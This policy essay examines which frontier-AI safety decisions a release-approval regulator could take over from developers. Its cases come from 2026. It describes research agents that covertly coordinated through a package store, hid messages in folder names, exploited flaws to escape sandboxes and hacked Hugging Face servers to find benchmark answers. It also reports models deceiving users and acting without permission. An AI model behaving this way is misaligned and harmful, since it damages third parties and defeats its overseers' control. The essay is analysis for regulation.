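Even when officials could take a model off the market, they have left most of the work of making it safe to the developer. A permanent approval law would give outsiders a firmer say. Under the best version of such a law, a competent, well-staffed agency could refuse any release and would face no deadline. But a developer makes at least eight kinds of decision that affect safety from a model's training to its retirement, and the agency would rule directly on only a few of them.

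### How hard to test

The agency could take over part of this decision by listing compulsory tests, setting how many times each must be run, and running some of the tests itself. The number of runs matters most for rare behaviour, because a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000.

Officials can require 3,000 test runs, but they can't name a behaviour to look for if nobody has seen it yet. The staff who watched the model during training have the best guesses about what it might do. The developer would still decide how hard they look and how far they follow up an odd result. The agency could judge their effort only afterwards, from their records.

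### How to read an ambiguous result

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It interpreted an uncertain result cautiously, well before a release approver would have seen the model. Government officials knew about the resulting delay because "OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

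Anthropic made a finer judgment about Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. In the system card, it found that the model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. The lower threshold covers help with known weapons, and the higher one covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. No single test separates the two, and Anthropic already doubted its quick biology tests, so the finding rested on judgment as well as measurement.

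An approver could take over this decision more completely than any other. Officials with the same evidence might have agreed with Anthropic, or they might have placed Opus 5.5 above the higher threshold and demanded stronger protections, but either way they would have been responsible for the result.

But developers also have to interpret results throughout training and internal use, when no application is pending. After problems with its long-running model in the summer, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. An outsider might have rated that as more serious, especially after the attack on Hugging Face.

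### Whether to use the model inside the company

That attack began with a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company trained several research models in May and June, including Internal Model 1, which is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on these models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many of the agents had no internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

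On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to stop what followed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
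- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and overloaded it, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders in charge did not realise what the message board meant, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

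The next day, agents got back onto the internet through another flaw and rebuilt the message board, using folder names as messages. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

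Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They broke in using 14 exposed user credentials and previously unknown flaws in its software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the right string, but their written reasoning shows they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

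#### What an approver would have seen

A release approver would never have received Internal Model 1, but it might well have been reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI released Sol to selected partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, so the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing both came during the government's informal review.

Even a careful reviewer might have cleared Sol, because customers got a version with protections that the tests had left out. In its own tests after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, though it calls those experiments preliminary. It also found that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that the main danger lay in how OpenAI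 was testing its models and that the product on sale was much safer.

Approval might even create more danger of this kind, because an agency that wants to know a model's full ability will ask for tests with the safeguards off. OpenAI was running that kind of test in July.

A rule on internal deployment could also have missed the attack, because OpenAI was testing the model and had not deployed it internally. OpenAI's June blueprint calls for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which on a plain reading excludes this attack. Anthropic's framework would have regular risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the models on sale, and a model about the size of Sol might not qualify.

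An agency with authority over development could set conditions for dangerous tests and inspect the logs later. To prevent the attack, it would have had to spot a problem that OpenAI's own responders had misjudged, and do so in the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. Still, an official who routinely received such alerts might have asked why the run was continuing.

OpenAI set the terms of outside scrutiny afterwards. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sightings in May and the advice not to stop the run in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes both among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A public investigator could have chosen its own dates.

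#### When to pause training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and then restarted each kind of work separately. It then paused training for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The difference could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepare for stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both positions may have been reasonable, since the companies had different models and different weaknesses to repair.

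OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got round a block on outside connections on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, but if it did, staff were about two hours late.

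OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

An approver that reviewed only releases would have had no say in either pause. Legislators could require developers to get permission to restart after a serious incident, much as the FAA decided when the 737 MAX could fly again. The agency would then need people who could inspect a research network within days. Developers would also have a reason to describe a safety pause as maintenance, to avoid needing permission to restart.

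### Whether and when to submit

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived users more than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

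The model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The balance is difficult because persistence helps a model finish hard work, but in the July attack it also kept the ExploitGym agents looking for ways round their limits.

An approving agency would never have seen GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI did not reach the point of submitting it. If it had, the agency might well have approved the model. Most of the bills in Congress concern mass casualties or enormous damage, and a model that misreports its work could still pass a test for those risks. GPT-6 Astra, which has Critical cyber ability, was also already on sale, so the added danger from GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked small. OpenAI's own standard was probably stricter here than a catastrophic-risk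 law would have been.

An agency can rule only on the applications developers make, and it can't compel a release, even of a model that would do a great deal of good. The developer would choose when to apply, how finished the model should be and which version to put forward. It could also keep working on a model it had decided not to release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the problems while refining the underlying model, and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November.

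### How strict to make the safeguards

An approver could set a minimum for how many harmful requests a filter blocks and a maximum for how many harmless ones it blocks. The developer would choose a setting within those limits, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers send a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
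|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 100 | 10 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |

The stricter filter stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each extra harmful request stopped. That tradeoff is worth making if the harmful requests could help someone attack a power grid, but not if they would produce only crude spam. Both filters would meet a requirement to stop 90% of harmful requests, and a developer that wanted to keep its customers would prefer the looser one.

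By contrast, OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards that it expected to get in users' way more than it ultimately intended, and it set a stricter boundary for accounts it considered high-risk. It planned to adjust the filters as it learned from use. An approver could check a sample of those adjustments, but if it had to approve each one, fixes to a filter that blocked too much or too little would be delayed.

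### Whom to admit first

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

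An approver would have had little to refuse, because Anthropic was not asking to sell the model to the public. If the law counted access for selected partners as a release, the agency could have examined the list of partners. It could also have written the list itself, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5 in June.

Officials know more about which hospitals or power companies foreign hackers are targeting, while the developer knows more about which customers can use the model and keep it secure. Early access is also commercially valuable, so whoever writes the list of early customers gives them an advantage. The agency should probably set the criteria and audit the list, with the developer choosing the names. The developer would still be the one to decide that a model needs a restricted launch, as Anthropic did in April.

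### When to restrict or withdraw

An approver can take over the decision to withdraw a released model if the law also lets it order models off the market. The developer would usually still act first, because it sees the complaints and logs. OpenAI, for example, acted on its own initiative when it reversed an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. An agency that had approved a model would also have a reason to hesitate, since withdrawing it would suggest the approval was a mistake.

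The developer would still make almost all decisions about smaller restrictions. It might suspend individual customers, switch off tools or slow down suspicious accounts thousands of times before a problem was serious enough to involve a regulator. An agency could inspect those decisions in bulk but could hardly make each one itself.

### What to do beyond the minimum

By definition, an approver that sets a minimum can't decide whether a developer goes beyond it, although it can raise the minimum later. Much of what developers did in 2026 went beyond such a minimum, including restricting Mythos Preview and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

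Raising the minimum could discourage voluntary precautions. Suppose a developer volunteers to monitor all internal use of its models, and the next year the agency requires every developer to do the same. The public gains if the measure works, but a developer that expects every voluntary precaution to become permanent has a reason to volunteer fewer. The agency could offer something in return, such as a shorter review for companies that do more than it requires.

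The table summarises the eight decisions under a law that requires approval before release.

| Decision | What an approver could do | Why | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard to test | Set a minimum, and check the rest afterwards | Staff see the clues during training | OpenAI's long-running model |
| How to read an ambiguous result | Take it over for a submitted model | Both sides can examine the same evidence, but only once the developer applies | Opus 5.5's weapons thresholds; Astra's cyber finding |
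| Whether to use or test the model internally | Not reach it, unless the law also covers development | Nothing comes up for approval | Hugging Face attack; OpenAI's training pauses |
| Whether and when to submit | Not reach it | The developer makes the application | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| How strict to make the safeguards | Set a minimum and a limit on false alarms | The developer adjusts filters constantly | Astra's filters at launch |
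| Whom to admit first | Take it over, or set criteria and check the list | Officials can vet a short list | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 |
| When to restrict or withdraw | Take over major withdrawals, and check the rest | The developer usually learns of trouble first | Claude Fable 5 |
| What to do beyond the minimum | Not reach it | Anything compulsory becomes part of the minimum | Mythos Preview; GPT-6.1 Astra |

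### Regulating how the company is run

Legislators could try to settle some of these decisions in advance with detailed rules. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) when that is likely to work and when a regulator should concentrate on how a company manages its risks. They describe a company's work in three stages, and a regulator can step in at any of them:

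- **Acting.** The regulator prescribes what the company does, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. This suits industries whose companies are much alike.
- **Output.** The regulator limits the result, such as the amount of pollution, and leaves the method to the company. This works when inspectors can measure the result reliably.
- **Planning.** The regulator makes the company identify its own hazards, choose controls, check that they work and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and they recommend it when companies differ and results are hard to measure.

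Food safety is one of their main examples. American rules introduced in the 1990s require meat and seafood processors to identify the points at which food could become unsafe, set limits for each, and record what they do when something goes wrong. Inspectors check these procedures as well as the food.

The message board at OpenAI shows why the other two methods work poorly for frontier AI. To prescribe the right action, officials would have needed to foresee that agents would leave notes in a package store and later hide messages in folder names. A rule against breaking into other companies' computers is easy to write, but officials can punish a developer under it only after the damage, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic.

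A planning rule would have required OpenAI to decide beforehand who must hear about an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI clarified those rules after the attack. It already had an incident response plan, so an inspector who checked only whether a plan existed would have found one. A useful inspection would have tested the plan by raising a false alarm and timing how long it took to reach somebody with the authority to act.

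Some evidence suggests that planning rules work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention planning with factories elsewhere. Toxic releases fell more at the factories that had to plan, but the difference faded after about six years. Factories can save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so their interests overlapped with the public's. A frontier developer also wants to avoid disasters, but it has less to gain from a precaution that delays a release while a competitor goes ahead.

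California's SB 53, which relies on developers to design their own precautions, applies much of this approach to AI. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave people exposed, so the law aims to produce better evidence. Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework it had published in 2025.

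A legislature can use both methods. The FAA certifies each aircraft design. It has also required large airlines to run formal safety management systems since 2018, and it extended that requirement to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. An AI agency could likewise approve each major release and, between releases, inspect how the company handles tests, alerts and internal use. That would bring officials closer to the decisions involved in the July attack than release approval alone, though they would still mostly be checking what the company had decided.

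### Whether approval would make developers less careful

If so many decisions stay with the developer, an approval law could do harm by making the developer less careful with them. The developer might relax because it expects the agency to catch its mistakes. It might also treat the legal minimum as its target, or use the approval as a defence in lawsuits.

#### When a second check stops helping

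The first worry depends on how good the agency is. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the developer catches on its own, and r the share of the remaining ones that the agency catches. If the developer's share falls to d′ once it has an agency behind it, more dangerous models reach the public than before when

(1 − d′) × (1 − r) > 1 − d.

Suppose the developer catches 80% of problems on its own, so 20% get through. If the agency catches 80% of what the developer misses, approval helps unless the developer stops testing altogether. If the agency catches only 30%, more problems get through than before once the developer's own share falls below about 71%. A company could easily slip those nine percentage points if it cut its testing budget because officials now repeat the work. A weak approver can therefore leave the public worse off than no approver, even if it never makes a worse decision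 than the developer would.

#### The minimum as the target

Drug companies' unfinished follow-up studies support the second worry, and the painkiller Vioxx shows how a lack of urgency after approval can harm patients. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial published the next year found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts. It kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug after a trial comparing it with a placebo clearly showed the danger.

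Merck chose the convenient explanation, which is a reason not to trust companies with ambiguous results. But the FDA also had the first trial's data, and in 2002 it added a warning to the label without removing the drug. Merck withdrew the drug itself, based on evidence from a later trial of its own. Approval had left Merck responsible for the drug but had not made it act quickly.

#### Approval as a defence in court

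Whether approval protects a company from lawsuits is a legal choice, and American law has barred some suits over approved products while allowing others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most thorough form of approval for medical devices barred most claims for damages under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim by Diana Levine, who had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The court held that the manufacturer remained responsible for its warnings even though the FDA had approved the label.

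FDA approval of Vioxx did not protect Merck from lawsuits over the drug, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims. The threat of such payments gives a company a reason to keep looking for problems after approval. That reason would be weaker if approval barred lawsuits.

Both leading developers' proposals would keep liability in place. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules should not confer immunity or a presumption against liability, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours. But neither company was proposing a compulsory licence, and a developer that had to wait for permission might well ask for legal protection in return. Legislators should refuse, at least for problems the developer knew about and the agency did not.

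#### Safety staff and their employers

The opposite view is that requiring approval would strengthen the people inside a company who want to slow down. A safety researcher who thinks a test is inadequate can now appeal only to managers, who also care about the launch date. If the company needed an agency's approval, the researcher could point out that the application would probably fail, which would give managers a financial reason to listen.

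Drug regulation offers some evidence for this. The FDA's manufacturing rules require each company to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients and finished batches. The unit's staff work for the company, but the sales department can't simply take away their authority, because federal law requires it. Companies also abandon many drugs after disappointing trials without applying for approval, partly because they know what the agency will ask for.

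Aviation shows that approval alone doesn't make managers listen to safety warnings. In June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, a design the FAA had certified, blew open in flight over Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a memo predicting that more doors would open and that the aircraft would usually be lost. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on, and the FAA accepted a voluntary repair programme instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974, a door blew out on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Almost half a century later, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX still reported pressure from their company.

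Safety staff gain influence from a regulator mainly when it hears from them directly and is willing to act on what they say. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had no such regulator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they had also raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

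Whoever was right in that dispute, a developer chooses a model's design before training, long before it applies for approval to release the model. An agency could let staff raise such a concern in confidence while the design could still be changed. It could also announce early that it would refuse any model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. The researchers could have cited such a rule in the argument with their managers.
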